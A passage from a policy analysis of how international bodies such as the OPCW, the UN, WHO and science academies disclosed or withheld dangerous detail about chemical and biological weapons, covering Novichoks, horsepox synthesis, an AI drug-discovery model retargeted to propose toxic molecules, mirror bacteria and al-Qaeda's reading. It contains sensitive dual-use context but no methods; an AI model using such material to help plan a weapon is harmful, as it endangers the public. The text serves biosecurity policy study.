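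The negotiators designed this system mainly for inspections, so, like the BWC rules drafted in the 1990s, it mostly protects the owners of information rather than the people it could be used to harm. The Director-General could perhaps stretch "damage to the machinery of the treaty" to cover a passage that would help someone make a weapon, which the OPCW could then keep confidential, but the annex contains no test for recognising such a passage.

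In 2019 OPCW staff proposed a digital library of scientific and technical documents, including material on how industry produces chemicals and on chemicals that have been used as weapons. Although everything in it would be non-confidential, the staff suggested dividing it into restricted and unrestricted collections. The board supported the idea but thought someone first had to define what belonged in the library.

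### What the board wrote about Novichoks before 2018

Nerve agents are poisons that disrupt signals between nerves and muscles and can kill by stopping a victim's breathing. Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly investigated. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces how the OPCW dealt with them. Alexander Kelle, a political scientist, was a policy officer at the OPCW from 2013 to 2019.

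A former Soviet scientist described Novichoks in a book published in 2008, and the OPCW's board discussed them in 2011. In its 2012 report for the April 2013 Review Conference, the board said it had "insufficient peer reviewed scientific information in order to perform a technical assessment". Another paper for that conference, on the OPCW website, summarized this as the board having insufficient information to comment on the agents' existence or properties. The original wording is narrower because it leaves open whether governments held information that no journal had published.

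In its public report, the board summarised the book's claims about the new agents but added nothing further. This was a poor way to handle an information hazard, because it drew some attention to the claims, although the book was already on sale, and gave doctors and laboratories nothing they could use.

The drawback became clearer after the attack in Salisbury in March 2018, when the Director-General asked the board for advice on new types of nerve agent. The board wanted inspectors to be able to detect these chemicals in the field, protect themselves and treat anyone exposed, and it wanted laboratories to have reference data for identifying the chemicals in samples. It found none of the information needed for this work in the open literature. The OPCW could have started preparing years earlier if governments with relevant knowledge had shared it in confidence.

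Earlier preparation might have helped the people who responded to the attack, but it probably would not have prevented it, because the attackers already had the agent. On 30 June 2018, three days before the board completed its advice, the same chemical poisoned people in nearby Amesbury, and one died. Nobody can say whether better reference data or medical guidance would have changed that outcome.

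The board could not have ended the silence alone, because it had no verified facts to publish and could not compel governments to provide any. The Director-General asked all States Parties for information in May 2018. According to Kelle, only Russia publicly acknowledged answering, and it sent scientific papers and patents that were already public. Other governments may have replied privately.

The lack of authoritative information also left room for false claims. Some patents for treatments or protective equipment included the word "Novichok" in long lists of poisons. In political arguments after the Salisbury attack, people cited such patents as evidence that countries other than the Soviet Union had invented the agents. Kelle found that the patents could not support this claim. An OPCW assessment in 2013 might have made such claims easier to rebut, but the board lacked the facts it would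 have needed.

### Two versions of the Salisbury report

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The British government accused Russia, which denied responsibility. At Britain's request, an OPCW team took its own samples from the victims and the surroundings, and several laboratories analysed them independently.

The Technical Secretariat wrote up the results in two versions. According to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018), it released a summary on 12 April and presented the full, classified report to the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body, on 18 April. The summary made public that the laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Kelle notes that the OPCW described it only as a toxic chemical, not as a Novichok. According to The Trench, a disarmament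 blog, the OPCW also protects the identity of the laboratories that test such samples.

This division worked fairly well because the main finding was easy to separate from the sensitive details. Newspaper readers needed to know whether independent chemists agreed with the British government, and they could understand the answer without seeing a molecular structure. A forecast is harder to divide this way. If experts warn that some step towards a biological weapon will soon become much easier, readers can't judge the warning without some of the reasoning behind it.

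The summary also required readers to trust the OPCW. Russia challenged the integrity of the OPCW's investigative procedures, as it had over Syria, and outside chemists could not settle the matter by examining the laboratory reports. The OPCW could answer that it had collected the samples itself and that more than one laboratory had reached the same result. A committee that only reads and discusses other people's research has no comparable defence for a conclusion whose basis it keeps secret.

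The board's own advice on nerve agents followed on 3 July 2018. The 2019 session report summarises its recommendations without describing the chemicals, and records that the board urged governments to share information "in a manner minimising any proliferation risk". The session report links to most of the earlier board reports it cites, but it gives only a reference number and a date for this advice and omits it from its list of journal articles. These are small signs, but they suggest that the OPCW handled this text more cautiously than the board's other work.

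### What listing the agents revealed

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, so Novichoks were illegal from the start. The treaty also has three public lists, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1, the strictest, contains the most toxic chemicals known to have served as weapons and the last ingredients needed to make them. States Parties had never changed the schedules before Salisbury.

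In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of nerve agents to Schedule 1. Russia responded with five proposals. The Executive Council approved the joint proposal in January 2019 and voted down the Russian proposals in February. After objections on both sides, the Conference of States Parties adopted the joint proposal and a reduced Russian one by consensus in November 2019. The changes took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

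Governments often raised the danger of proliferation during these talks, because a list of banned chemicals also shows which chemicals work as weapons. The joint proposal reduced this danger by defining its chemical families very broadly. Kelle estimates that they include about 300 billion possible structures, not counting some further variations. The final text combines such families with a few narrower entries. It also gives specific chemicals as examples, which reveals more than the broad families do, but it never uses the word "Novichok" or mentions that anyone has used one of these agents. It contains no instructions for making, storing or spreading them.

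Diplomats weakened this discretion by stating publicly that the Salisbury chemical belonged to one of the proposed families. The schedules and the speeches together reveal more than either does alone. States Parties to the BWC could easily make the same mistake if their experts wrote a careful report and delegates then said in an open meeting which incident or laboratory it referred to.

Listing the agents also officially recognized them as some of the most dangerous chemicals in existence, which is an attention hazard. This probably drew little extra attention by late 2019, since the attack had been in the news around the world for more than a year. The hazard would have been more serious in 2013, when few people outside a small circle of specialists had heard of the agents. The OPCW could still have acted then, because governments could have given detection data to its laboratories without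 changing the public schedules.

Listing the new chemicals had practical benefits. States that work with them must declare their facilities and accept inspections, and the Technical Secretariat issued guidance on how to comply. In 2021 and 2022 the Executive Council approved new reference data for the database that inspectors use. Scientists have also published work on detecting the agents and breaking them down safely, although some would have done so after Salisbury anyway. Listing placed little burden on industry, because OPCW staff knew of no commercial use for the chemicals. Such easy cases are rare in biology, where most of the organisms and techniques that worry specialists also have uses in medicine or research, so publicly marking them as dangerous could deter legitimate work.

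In August 2020, within three months of the changes to the schedules taking effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW reported that the poison was related to the newly listed agents but was not on any of the schedules. Anyone reading a public list can see what it leaves out. There is no evidence that the attackers chose the poison because it was unlisted, and they may have had it long before the listing. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, so governments should rely more on the treaty's general ban.

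### How the board's report on AI handles misuse

In 2025 the OPCW ran a temporary working group on artificial intelligence, with 15 members from 14 States Parties. The Director-General asked the group, among other things, which "red flags" might reveal misuse of an AI system. The group met three times, and the OPCW posted a summary of each meeting. The last, OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working Group* (2025), appeared eleven weeks after the meeting.

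The group's final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is also public and runs to about 120 pages. CBW Events dates the report to 3 March 2026. The OPCW announced it in a press release on 11 March, almost two months before the board's next scheduled session. The main topics in the OPCW's slides on the findings (OPCW, 2026) include risks and signs of misuse.

The paper openly discusses why AI could make chemical weapons easier to produce. It explains that would-be makers used to need ingredients, equipment, and long experience of fixing failed reactions and increasing production. Software can now suggest ways to make a chemical and shorten the search for one that works. Automated laboratories, some of which customers can operate over the internet, may also reduce the need for practical skill. Researchers had already used a drug-discovery model to propose toxic molecules, which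 showed that AI could help design them.

This account shows governments which obstacles are shrinking and why, without showing an attacker how to overcome them. A government can respond by asking software companies to check their customers or by monitoring remote laboratories. When discussing suppliers of synthesis-planning software, the group describes four kinds of service and notes that some have little or no user verification, but it doesn't name any companies.

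The group's recommendations will be harder to carry out in public. The group wants the Technical Secretariat to keep an up-to-date list of suppliers, paying special attention to those that let anyone use their tools without verification. The list would help officials decide whom to contact, but would also show someone planning a poisoning where to find the least protected software. The recommendation does not specify who should be able to read it.

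The proposed signs of misuse raise a similar problem. The report gives four possible examples:

- somebody acquires or makes toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason
- a user makes unusual queries on a synthesis platform
- a user sends sensitive queries through an anonymous connection
- somebody rapidly develops new chemical ingredients.

These are general enough to publish, since most people who wanted to avoid suspicion would think of them on their own. A working version would have to define "unusual", perhaps by the number or type of queries, and anyone who knew the threshold could stay below it. The group suggests developing the full list in workshops with experts from States Parties and sharing it with governments. The OPCW could then publish the general idea and give the exact thresholds only to the authorities that use them.

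The group's most sensitive recommendation is that the Technical Secretariat explore using AI to map the chemicals related to known warfare agents and to look for ways of making such agents that existing controls might miss. The results could help the OPCW prepare detectors and help governments close gaps in their controls, but they would also be extremely useful to an attacker. The OPCW revealed that such gaps may exist when it published the recommendation, but it can still classify the findings.

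### What the BWC lacks

A science body under the BWC could copy much of the OPCW's public practice with little difficulty. It could post its reports and meeting summaries, publish suitable advice in journals and describe dangers at the level of detail that the AI group chose. It would have far more trouble following the recommendation to search for gaps in controls. For a similar search in biology, the BWC would have no laboratory of its own to do the work, no system for classifying the results and no official with the authority to decide who could see them.

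The Technical Secretariat can limit a sensitive meeting to cleared staff and hold the documents under an established procedure. The BWC's Implementation Support Unit has a handful of officials and no equivalent system. The three additional posts proposed in the 2025 draft would help it organise meetings and edit reports, but would not by themselves provide secure storage or a way to investigate a leak.

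Because the BWC has no inspectors, a science body advising it would receive no inspection results. It would therefore have fewer secrets to protect, and its members could work mostly from published research. But the OPCW's inspectors and partner laboratories are a natural audience for restricted technical information. They can use reference data to identify a poison even if the public never sees the data. The BWC has no such audience, so its experts would have to send a restricted warning to governments and rely on each one to pass it to the right hospital or laboratory.

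## How published international assessments handled dangerous detail

International expert groups have published assessments of biological and chemical weapons since 1969, and the oldest reports contain the most dangerous detail. Most of these groups, like the proposed BWC science body, had no inspectors or partner laboratories that could use a restricted version, so they had to decide what everyone could read.

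### Doses and casualty estimates in 1969 and 1970

In 1968 the UN General Assembly asked Secretary-General U Thant for a report on chemical and biological weapons. He appointed 14 experts, including an American medical director, a Soviet chemist, and scientists from India, Mexico and Ethiopia. Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser, drafted the English text, according to the Zuckerman Archive's *UN Group of Consultant Experts on Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons*. The group met three times between January and June 1969 and agreed unanimously, and the UN sold the report to anyone for a dollar.

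The United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969) was meant to draw public attention. The experts hoped that "an aroused public" would demand the elimination of these weapons. They named dozens of diseases that an attacker could use against people, animals or crops. For several diseases, they stated how many organisms it takes to infect a person, how easily a producer could grow them and how well they survive outside the body. They also worked through a hypothetical attack from an aircraft and compared the harm a single bomber could do using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

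The experts were just as frank about defence. They wrote that no effective warning system existed and explained why the available detectors gave too many false alarms. They estimated that civil defence for a developed country of 100 to 200 million people would cost more than $15–25 billion and still could not guarantee full protection. These findings supported their argument that a ban was the only way for governments to protect their people, but potential attackers could also learn from them that their targets had no effective defence.

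In 1969 the readers best able to exploit such figures were probably governments with weapons programmes, which would have learned little from them because they had their own test data. The figures are riskier today because many more people have the training and equipment to use them. The UN cannot withdraw the report, which has been in libraries for more than fifty years.

The report also gives conflicting impressions of how attractive these weapons are. In the foreword, U Thant repeated his 1968 warning that small laboratories could make them "quite cheaply, quickly and secretly". But the experts concluded that the weapons were "not a cheap substitute for other kinds of weapon", and stressed that weather and sunlight made their effects unpredictable. U Thant's warning contains no technical detail, but it is the greater attention hazard because it makes biological weapons look attractive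 to governments that can't afford nuclear ones.

Some of the most useful numbers in the report come from natural outbreaks. In New York in 1947, one traveller with smallpox started an outbreak of 12 cases, and the city vaccinated more than five million people within a month. In Moscow in 1960, after a single patient led to 46 cases, 5,500 teams vaccinated more than six million people in a week. A health minister can use these figures to judge how many vaccinators and doses a city would need, but they don't help anyone plan an attack.

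The message that reached the public was much simpler than the report. The New Zealand Press Association's *‘Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind’* opened with the experts' warning that biological and chemical weapons could get out of control. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a government review dated 10 November, listed the report among the developments that had drawn attention to the subject. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons later that month. At the United Nations, a draft resolution cited the report's conclusion and called for a treaty banning the weapons.

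The report probably helped the case for a ban, but there were many other pressures. Britain was already promoting a separate treaty on biological weapons, and the US Congress was asking questions after a nerve gas accident killed thousands of sheep in Utah. None of the arguments for a ban depended on the infectious dose of a particular germ. Still, by giving figures, the experts may have convinced officials that they knew their subject.

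At least one deletion from the text was made for diplomatic reasons rather than security. In October 1969 Herbert Blankenhorn, the West German ambassador in London, thanked Zuckerman for removing passages about Germany, according to the Zuckerman Archive's *Letter, Herbert Blankenhorn to SZ, 2/10/69*. The deletion protected West Germany's reputation, while figures for infectious doses remained in the document. Governments on the BWC's Review Group would have similar reasons to press for cuts, and an outsider could not easily tell whether a cut was made for diplomacy or for security.

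WHO had contributed material to the UN report, and in 1970 it published an expanded version of that material as *Health Aspects of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. Its consultants estimated how many people hypothetical attacks on cities would kill or disable, so that health authorities could see what they might face. Such estimates circulate for decades. A State of Oregon article on biological attacks contains a table of deaths and illnesses by disease for an imagined city. A table like this ranks diseases by how many people they would kill, and people can easily copy it without its original pages of caveats.

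SIPRI, which had also helped with the UN report, was writing a six-volume study of the subject at the time. In the preface to *The Prevention of CBW*, SIPRI's researchers considered whether publishing would encourage the spread of the weapons and decided to go ahead.

WHO's *Public health response to biological and chemical weapons* (2004) is the second edition of its 1970 report, and the new title reflects a change of emphasis. The book still has technical annexes on particular agents, but much of it explains how to prepare hospitals, detect unusual outbreaks and ask for foreign help. Its main advice is to strengthen ordinary disease surveillance instead of building a separate system for attacks. WHO left out some of the 1970 material without explaining why, and added that specialists might still find it interesting. Drawing attention to the omitted material was unwise if WHO cut any of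 it for security reasons.

### Smallpox and the horsepox disclosure

Smallpox no longer occurs in nature, and two laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States, hold the last known stocks of variola, the virus that causes it. A WHO committee oversees research on these stocks. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee's reports go to the World Health Assembly every year and are available online. The committee therefore has to write publicly about one of the most dangerous viruses known.

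WHO's work on smallpox made the same danger public in three steps, each more detailed than the one before. In April 2015, WHO convened a scientific group to examine what synthetic biology meant for smallpox. Governments discussed the result at the World Health Assembly in May 2016. A later WHO paper summarises the point in one sentence, saying that it had become possible to create the virus with "publicly available information and common laboratory procedures". Governments needed to know this because they had argued for decades about whether to destroy the last stocks, and doing so would no longer ensure that smallpox was gone for good.

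The second step came that November, when David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, told the committee that his team had made horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Berger (2024), in a case study of policymakers' response, writes that the work took six months and cost only $100,000. WHO's report of the meeting, published in 2017 before the scientific paper, noted that the work had not required exceptional skill, much money or much time. By then the company that paid for the research had also announced it.

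The committee's report showed that what had been a theoretical possibility could be done. That can encourage an attacker, but it also gave governments a strong reason to look at the companies that sell DNA. WHO already barred all but the two official laboratories from holding more than a fifth of the smallpox genome, but that rule did not stop anyone from ordering the DNA of a related virus. The remark about skill deserves some caution because Evans had worked with poxviruses for many years, and people with that much experience often underestimate how hard their work would be for others.

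In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published the full method after its dual-use committee had reviewed the manuscript and cleared it. The researchers said they wanted to test horsepox as a possibly safer smallpox vaccine. Critics objected that the paper explained how the team had overcome difficulties that anyone trying to make smallpox would also face.

Officials deciding whether to regulate DNA orders had what they needed from the second step. They knew the work was possible, roughly what it cost, and which industry had supplied the material. The third step mainly helped scientists check and extend the work, and may also have helped attackers. A BWC committee could stop at the second step even if a journal later went further.

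The smallpox committee has also left out detail, with mixed results. In 2014–15 it rejected three American proposals for research on live smallpox virus, and its report did not describe them. A *New York Times* film then revealed that at least one involved modifying the virus. In *Dangerous Proposal for “Gain of Function” Modification of Smallpox Virus* (2016), the campaign group Third World Network complained about the missing descriptions and asked governments never to approve such work. The omission may have been routine confidentiality for unsuccessful applicants. But the information came out anyway, days before the World Health Assembly met, and the committee lost the chance to explain its reasons first.

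### A drug-discovery model that proposed poisons

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, holds a regular conference on science that could affect the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions. Before the 2021 meeting, the organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak about how someone could misuse AI for drug discovery. The company's scientists had never seriously considered the question. Their software proposed new molecules and normally penalised any that it predicted would be toxic. For the conference, they had it look for toxicity instead.

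In less than six hours the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the scientists' threshold. These included known nerve agents, which the scientists had not given it as examples, and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company described the experiment in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), written with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory.

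The team made none of the molecules, withheld the new structures and the altered software, and described their approach only in outline. But they named one well-known nerve agent as a benchmark and acknowledged that other people could build a similar system from public data and free software. Withholding the structures therefore protected the results of this run more than the idea behind it. A reader with the right training could understand from a short description what the team had changed.

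Urbina and his colleagues accepted this drawback because they wanted to alert people who design drugs with AI, many of whom had never thought about weapons. They suggested giving outside users controlled access to such models, training students in ethics and setting up a hotline for reporting suspected misuse. Drug companies and universities could adopt these measures without waiting for a treaty.

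The chemist Derek Lowe, who writes a blog for *Science*, was less alarmed. He pointed out that anybody who wanted to cause mass casualties could more easily make one of the old nerve agents. If he is right, the new structures were less sensitive than they sounded, and the published numbers exaggerated the danger. The figure of 40,000 in six hours is memorable and therefore easily misunderstood. It counts computer predictions, most of which nobody has tested. The experiment has nonetheless shaped later advice, and the OPCW's working group on AI referred to this kind of work in its 2026 report.

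### The 2024 simulation of a BWC science body

The InterAcademy Partnership has come closest to testing the proposed Advisory Mechanism. It worked with the US National Academies to run a simulation about AI and biology in two stages, one for each of the planned standing bodies.

The first stage was an online meeting on 14 November 2023 to narrow the subject. It was held twice that day with the same agenda so that people in different time zones could attend. The second stage took place in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024, with 38 participants from 32 countries and 20 invited online observers. The chair came from the InterAcademy Partnership, the four vice-chairs from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, the United States and Switzerland, and the two rapporteurs from Iran and Argentina. The vice-chairs included Invernizzi, who co-wrote the drug-discovery paper, and Kavita Berger, who later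 wrote the horsepox case study.

Participants heard three briefings and then split into two groups. Each group discussed how AI could help or harm biotechnology, international cooperation and security. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The published report lists all participants and names the briefing speakers, but does not attribute any remark in the discussion. A scientific adviser drafted the report overnight, and the participants edited it together and accepted a preliminary version before they left.

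The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) is cautious. Participants singled out AI-designed proteins as immediately relevant to the treaty because someone could use the same tools to design toxins or infectious proteins. They also worried that AI could help alter known pathogens, including to make them infect other species. They did not name a particular virus or bacterium as a candidate, or give quantities or laboratory methods.

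They wrote more about obstacles. AI produces digital designs, and turning one into a biological material takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. Good data are scarce, and AI systems make errors without indicating which answers are wrong. Automated laboratories need engineers and programmers to keep them running. Participants noted that nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a weapon with AI. They also listed possible defences, such as screening orders for DNA, detecting outbreaks earlier and tracing the source of an attack.

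This level of detail is safe to publish, but it does not give a government much to act on. The report doesn't estimate when any of the obstacles might weaken or how likely the dangers are, and it doesn't rank the defences. The participants did not try to make recommendations, and mostly proposed an introductory guide to AI for diplomats and more study by a temporary working group that would include virologists and AI specialists. A health ministry with one official for the whole subject would find a sensible list of concerns but no reason to fund any particular one.

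General statements can also carry risks, even when they name no agent. Participants observed that traditional biological threats might offer "easier pathways" than AI-designed ones. Governments should hear this, because excitement about AI could draw money away from more likely dangers. But an attacker could also use this expert judgement to set priorities.

Some of the obstacles soon went out of date. The 2024 report described protein-design tools as unable to handle anything as complex as a virus. By August 2026, the chair of the BWC negotiations was citing reports that researchers had used AI to design new viruses. The participants had expected this kind of change and recommended continuous review. A government that relies on an outdated obstacle can wrongly think it still has time, so a science body that publishes obstacles must keep correcting them.

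InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024), a separate report on procedure by the organisers, concluded that the two-stage design worked and was more than a political compromise. It recommended "robust protocols that balance transparency and confidentiality" for sensitive information but did not draft any. The organisers had noticed the problem when they let diplomats and other scientists observe the meeting, which made it more transparent but let more people hear what was supposed to stay confidential.

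The simulation was much easier than the real task would be. The organisers invited every participant themselves, mainly for scientific merit, whereas governments would nominate the members of the real Review Group. Participants' name tags left out their countries so that they would speak as individuals. The topic was so broad that nobody needed to reveal a secret or a dangerous method to discuss it, and no government would lose anything from the outcome. The exercise is good evidence that scientists from 32 countries can agree on a harmless text in two days, but they never had to agree on whether to remove a harmful sentence.

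### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things have a mirror image, as a left hand has a right one, and life uses only one version of each. Natural proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of "left-handed" building blocks. Scientists can already make some mirror-image molecules, and a few hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from them, but no such organism exists.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, and might largely fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Many of the viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. In the worst case, it could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.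 The group, which included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, published the short article, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, with a technical report of about 300 pages.

The scientists said they were publishing to start a wide discussion while there was still time to prevent the danger. They estimated that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. Publishing this early was safer, because readers could not yet build one, and more useful, because the people closest to building one were well-intentioned academic researchers who would probably stop if they understood the risk. Some of the signatories had worked towards mirror cells themselves, and Adamala gave up her own research on them.

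A private warning would have been hard to arrange. Laboratories in several countries were developing the necessary parts for unrelated reasons, and nobody had a complete list of those laboratories. The group would also have had to persuade funders to refuse grants without telling other scientists why.

The long technical report is the more hazardous of the two documents. To show that the danger was plausible, it had to discuss how somebody might build such a bacterium and which steps remained unsolved. A determined state could treat that list of obstacles as a research plan. The justification was that independent experts needed enough detail to check an alarming claim about an organism nobody had seen. This is a good reason, because the claim rested on reasoning about immunology and ecology, and either could have been wrong.

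The warning led to action unusually quickly. Scientists held international meetings in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. Some researchers who work on mirror-image molecules for medicine objected that broad restrictions could stop useful projects. The group that issued the warning had asked funders not to support work on mirror bacteria, but had not proposed a general ban on mirror molecules.

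Giving up mirror bacteria was fairly easy, however, because hardly anyone made a living from them. Listing the Novichoks had been a similarly easy case in chemistry.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on the risks of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The section on biological and chemical weapons is a small part of the report and is written for officials who may know little about biology.

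The experts describe capabilities in general terms, saying that AI systems can provide information about pathogens and help people solve laboratory problems. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop weapons. The experts also say that the real danger is uncertain because a would-be attacker still has to obtain materials and carry out practical work.

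Most of the numbers describe tests or gaps in protection. For example, the experts report that only 3% of 375 AI tools for biology had any safeguards. A minister can see that voluntary protection is rare and ask developers or funders to act. An attacker learns that unprotected tools are common, which they could find out by trying a few, but does not get a list of the best ones.

Even so, the reference list weakens this discretion. The report cites more than a thousand sources, so a reader who wants the details behind a general sentence can look up the study it relies on. But scientific readers need the references to check the conclusions. A BWC committee would have the same problem whenever it summarised a sensitive paper in harmless words and then cited it. It could cite a review instead of the original experiment, but that would make its own work harder to verify.

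### Five kinds of detail compared

The documents can be compared by whether they name agents, methods and obstacles, give quantities, and propose defences.

| Document | Agents named | Methods named | Obstacles named | Quantities given | Defences proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 1969 | Dozens of diseases | Production and delivery, with a worked example | Weather, survival of the organism, cost, lack of control | Infectious doses, areas, casualties, costs | Mainly a ban, since protection would be inadequate |
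| WHO, 1970 | Many | Hypothetical attacks on cities | Uncertain effects | Casualties | Medical preparation and a ban |
| WHO smallpox committee, 2017 | Smallpox and horsepox | Assembly from synthetic DNA, in outline | Few, and described as modest | General scale of effort | Oversight of research and DNA |
| Drug-discovery paper, 2022 | One known nerve agent | Change to the software's goal, in outline | Making and testing the molecules | Hours and number of predictions | Controlled access, training, a hotline |
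| InterAcademy Partnership, 2024 | Broad classes only | Broad uses of AI | Laboratories, skills, data, errors | None about attacks | Several possibilities, without priorities |
| Mirror bacteria article and report, 2024 | One hypothetical kind of organism | Possible routes, at length in the technical report | Many unsolved steps | Years until it might be feasible | No attempts to build it, and no funding |
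| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Few | AI assistance, in general terms | Materials and practical work | Test results and share of tools with safeguards | Safeguards and controlled access |

Public reports sometimes have to name an agent. A warning about smallpox must mention smallpox, and doctors can't stock a vaccine without knowing which disease it prevents. A long list sorted by lethality is different because it helps an attacker plan. Methods are the hardest detail to justify publishing. An outline of how the harm could come about was enough for all the policies that followed these documents, although scientists needed more detail to check the claim about mirror bacteria.

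The word "quantities" causes confusion because it covers different things. The dose that infects a person or the area that a cloud would cover helps someone design an attack. The number of vaccinators in Moscow, the years before a technique becomes feasible and the share of tools without safeguards help governments decide how much to spend and how soon. The 1969 report contains both kinds, and it could have omitted most of the figures useful to an attacker without weakening its case for a treaty.

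Among these documents, the short mirror bacteria article got the clearest response relative to the operational detail it contained. It named a capability that did not yet exist, described the obstacles broadly, gave a rough date and called for specific action by researchers and funders. The simulation report contained even less that could help an attacker, but it recommended only further study. The smallpox committee's 2017 report comes close to the mirror bacteria article's approach, because it tied a demonstrated capability to an industry that governments could regulate.

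This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and comparing documents can't prove that the same approach would work elsewhere. The 1969 report printed far more detail and preceded a much bigger success, the BWC itself. Its vivid figures may have helped to persuade governments, and a discreet version might have had less effect. The reports also differ in their subjects, the fame of their authors and how ready governments already were to act. There is no record of who read any of them with harmful intent.

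The horsepox case is a somewhat better comparison because the same danger was described publicly at three levels of detail within three years, and WHO was able to warn its members without the most detailed description.

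## What weapons programmes and terrorist groups took from public sources

The argument for keeping a scientific warning secret is that an attacker could learn from it that biological weapons are worth having, which kind to pursue, or how to get past a practical difficulty. Public warnings did prompt interest in at least one well-documented case. Publications have sometimes guided a group's choices, but there is little evidence that a group ever solved its laboratory problems by reading alone.

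### Al-Zawahiri's memo

In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul. According to the seller, a thief had taken them from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military commander. A US intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used one of them (Taipei Times, 2002).

One file was a message to Atef from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, dated 15 April 1999. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it at length in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about the weapons. He wrote that despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew ..." by repeatedly expressing concern that they could be made simply from easily available materials.

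This is the clearest known case of an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a danger leads an attacker to think it is worth pursuing. He was interested in the claim that the weapons were easy to make, which he had heard from people who were evidently afraid of them. The warnings he remembered gave him no technical help.

It is less certain which warnings he meant. Milton Leitenberg, an American arms control researcher, points in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) to a television appearance by William Cohen, the US defence secretary, in November 1997. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. But Leitenberg relies on a private communication for the link, and Pita and Gunaratna call it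 only a possibility. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, thought a Japanese cult's nerve gas attack in 1995 had aroused al-Qaeda's interest.

The memo is also ambiguous about which weapons it refers to. Leitenberg reads "them" as biological weapons, while Bergen, who reprinted the passage in a book on bin Laden, reads "these weapons" as both biological and chemical.

Al-Qaeda already wanted to kill large numbers of people before the American warnings, which seem to have turned its ambition towards a weapon it had neglected. Its organisation, formalised in the early 1990s, included a committee on weapons of mass destruction. Harmouch (2026) writes that its leaders regarded acquiring such weapons as an obligation years before 2001, and bin Laden called it a religious duty. He also spoke of them as a deterrent against the United States, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's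 WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*.

The warnings also overstated how easy the weapons were to make. Leitenberg considers Cohen's prediction greatly exaggerated and argues that such inflated claims aroused interest "in the wrong audiences". A more accurate warning would have been less tempting to those audiences, so honesty from the experts of the proposed Advisory Mechanism would also serve security on this point.

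### What al-Qaeda did with its reading

The book also led al-Zawahiri to other works, including articles in *Science* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. He sent Atef a list of them and asked him to find someone who could obtain them. Leitenberg thinks the book may have been one of the volumes that SIPRI published in the 1970s after weighing the risk of spreading the weapons.

Al-Zawahiri passed on only general points from the book, such as how destructive the weapons are and how hard they are to defend against. Cutting every technical detail would not have removed these points.

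In December 2001, searchers at a training camp near Kandahar found 11 books and 21 journal papers, nearly all from the 1950s and 1960s. Leitenberg judged about half the books too general or historical to be of much practical use, but thought that the others and some of the papers could have helped. The documents also included long lists of references, which cited the UN's 1969 report on chemical and biological weapons. The UN had published that report to build support for a ban. People planning a weapon had noted it thirty years later, though the reference does not prove that anybody read it.

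Al-Qaeda did not get a weapon from the published literature. Al-Zawahiri had concluded that looking for a specialist would be "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way". The programme started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first specialist, the Pakistani microbiologist Abdur Rauf Ahmed, collected literature and visited a high-security laboratory, apparently in Britain, but he could not obtain a dangerous strain and complained about money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Ahmed's successor, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree, and the American-led invasion of Afghanistan ended his work within months.

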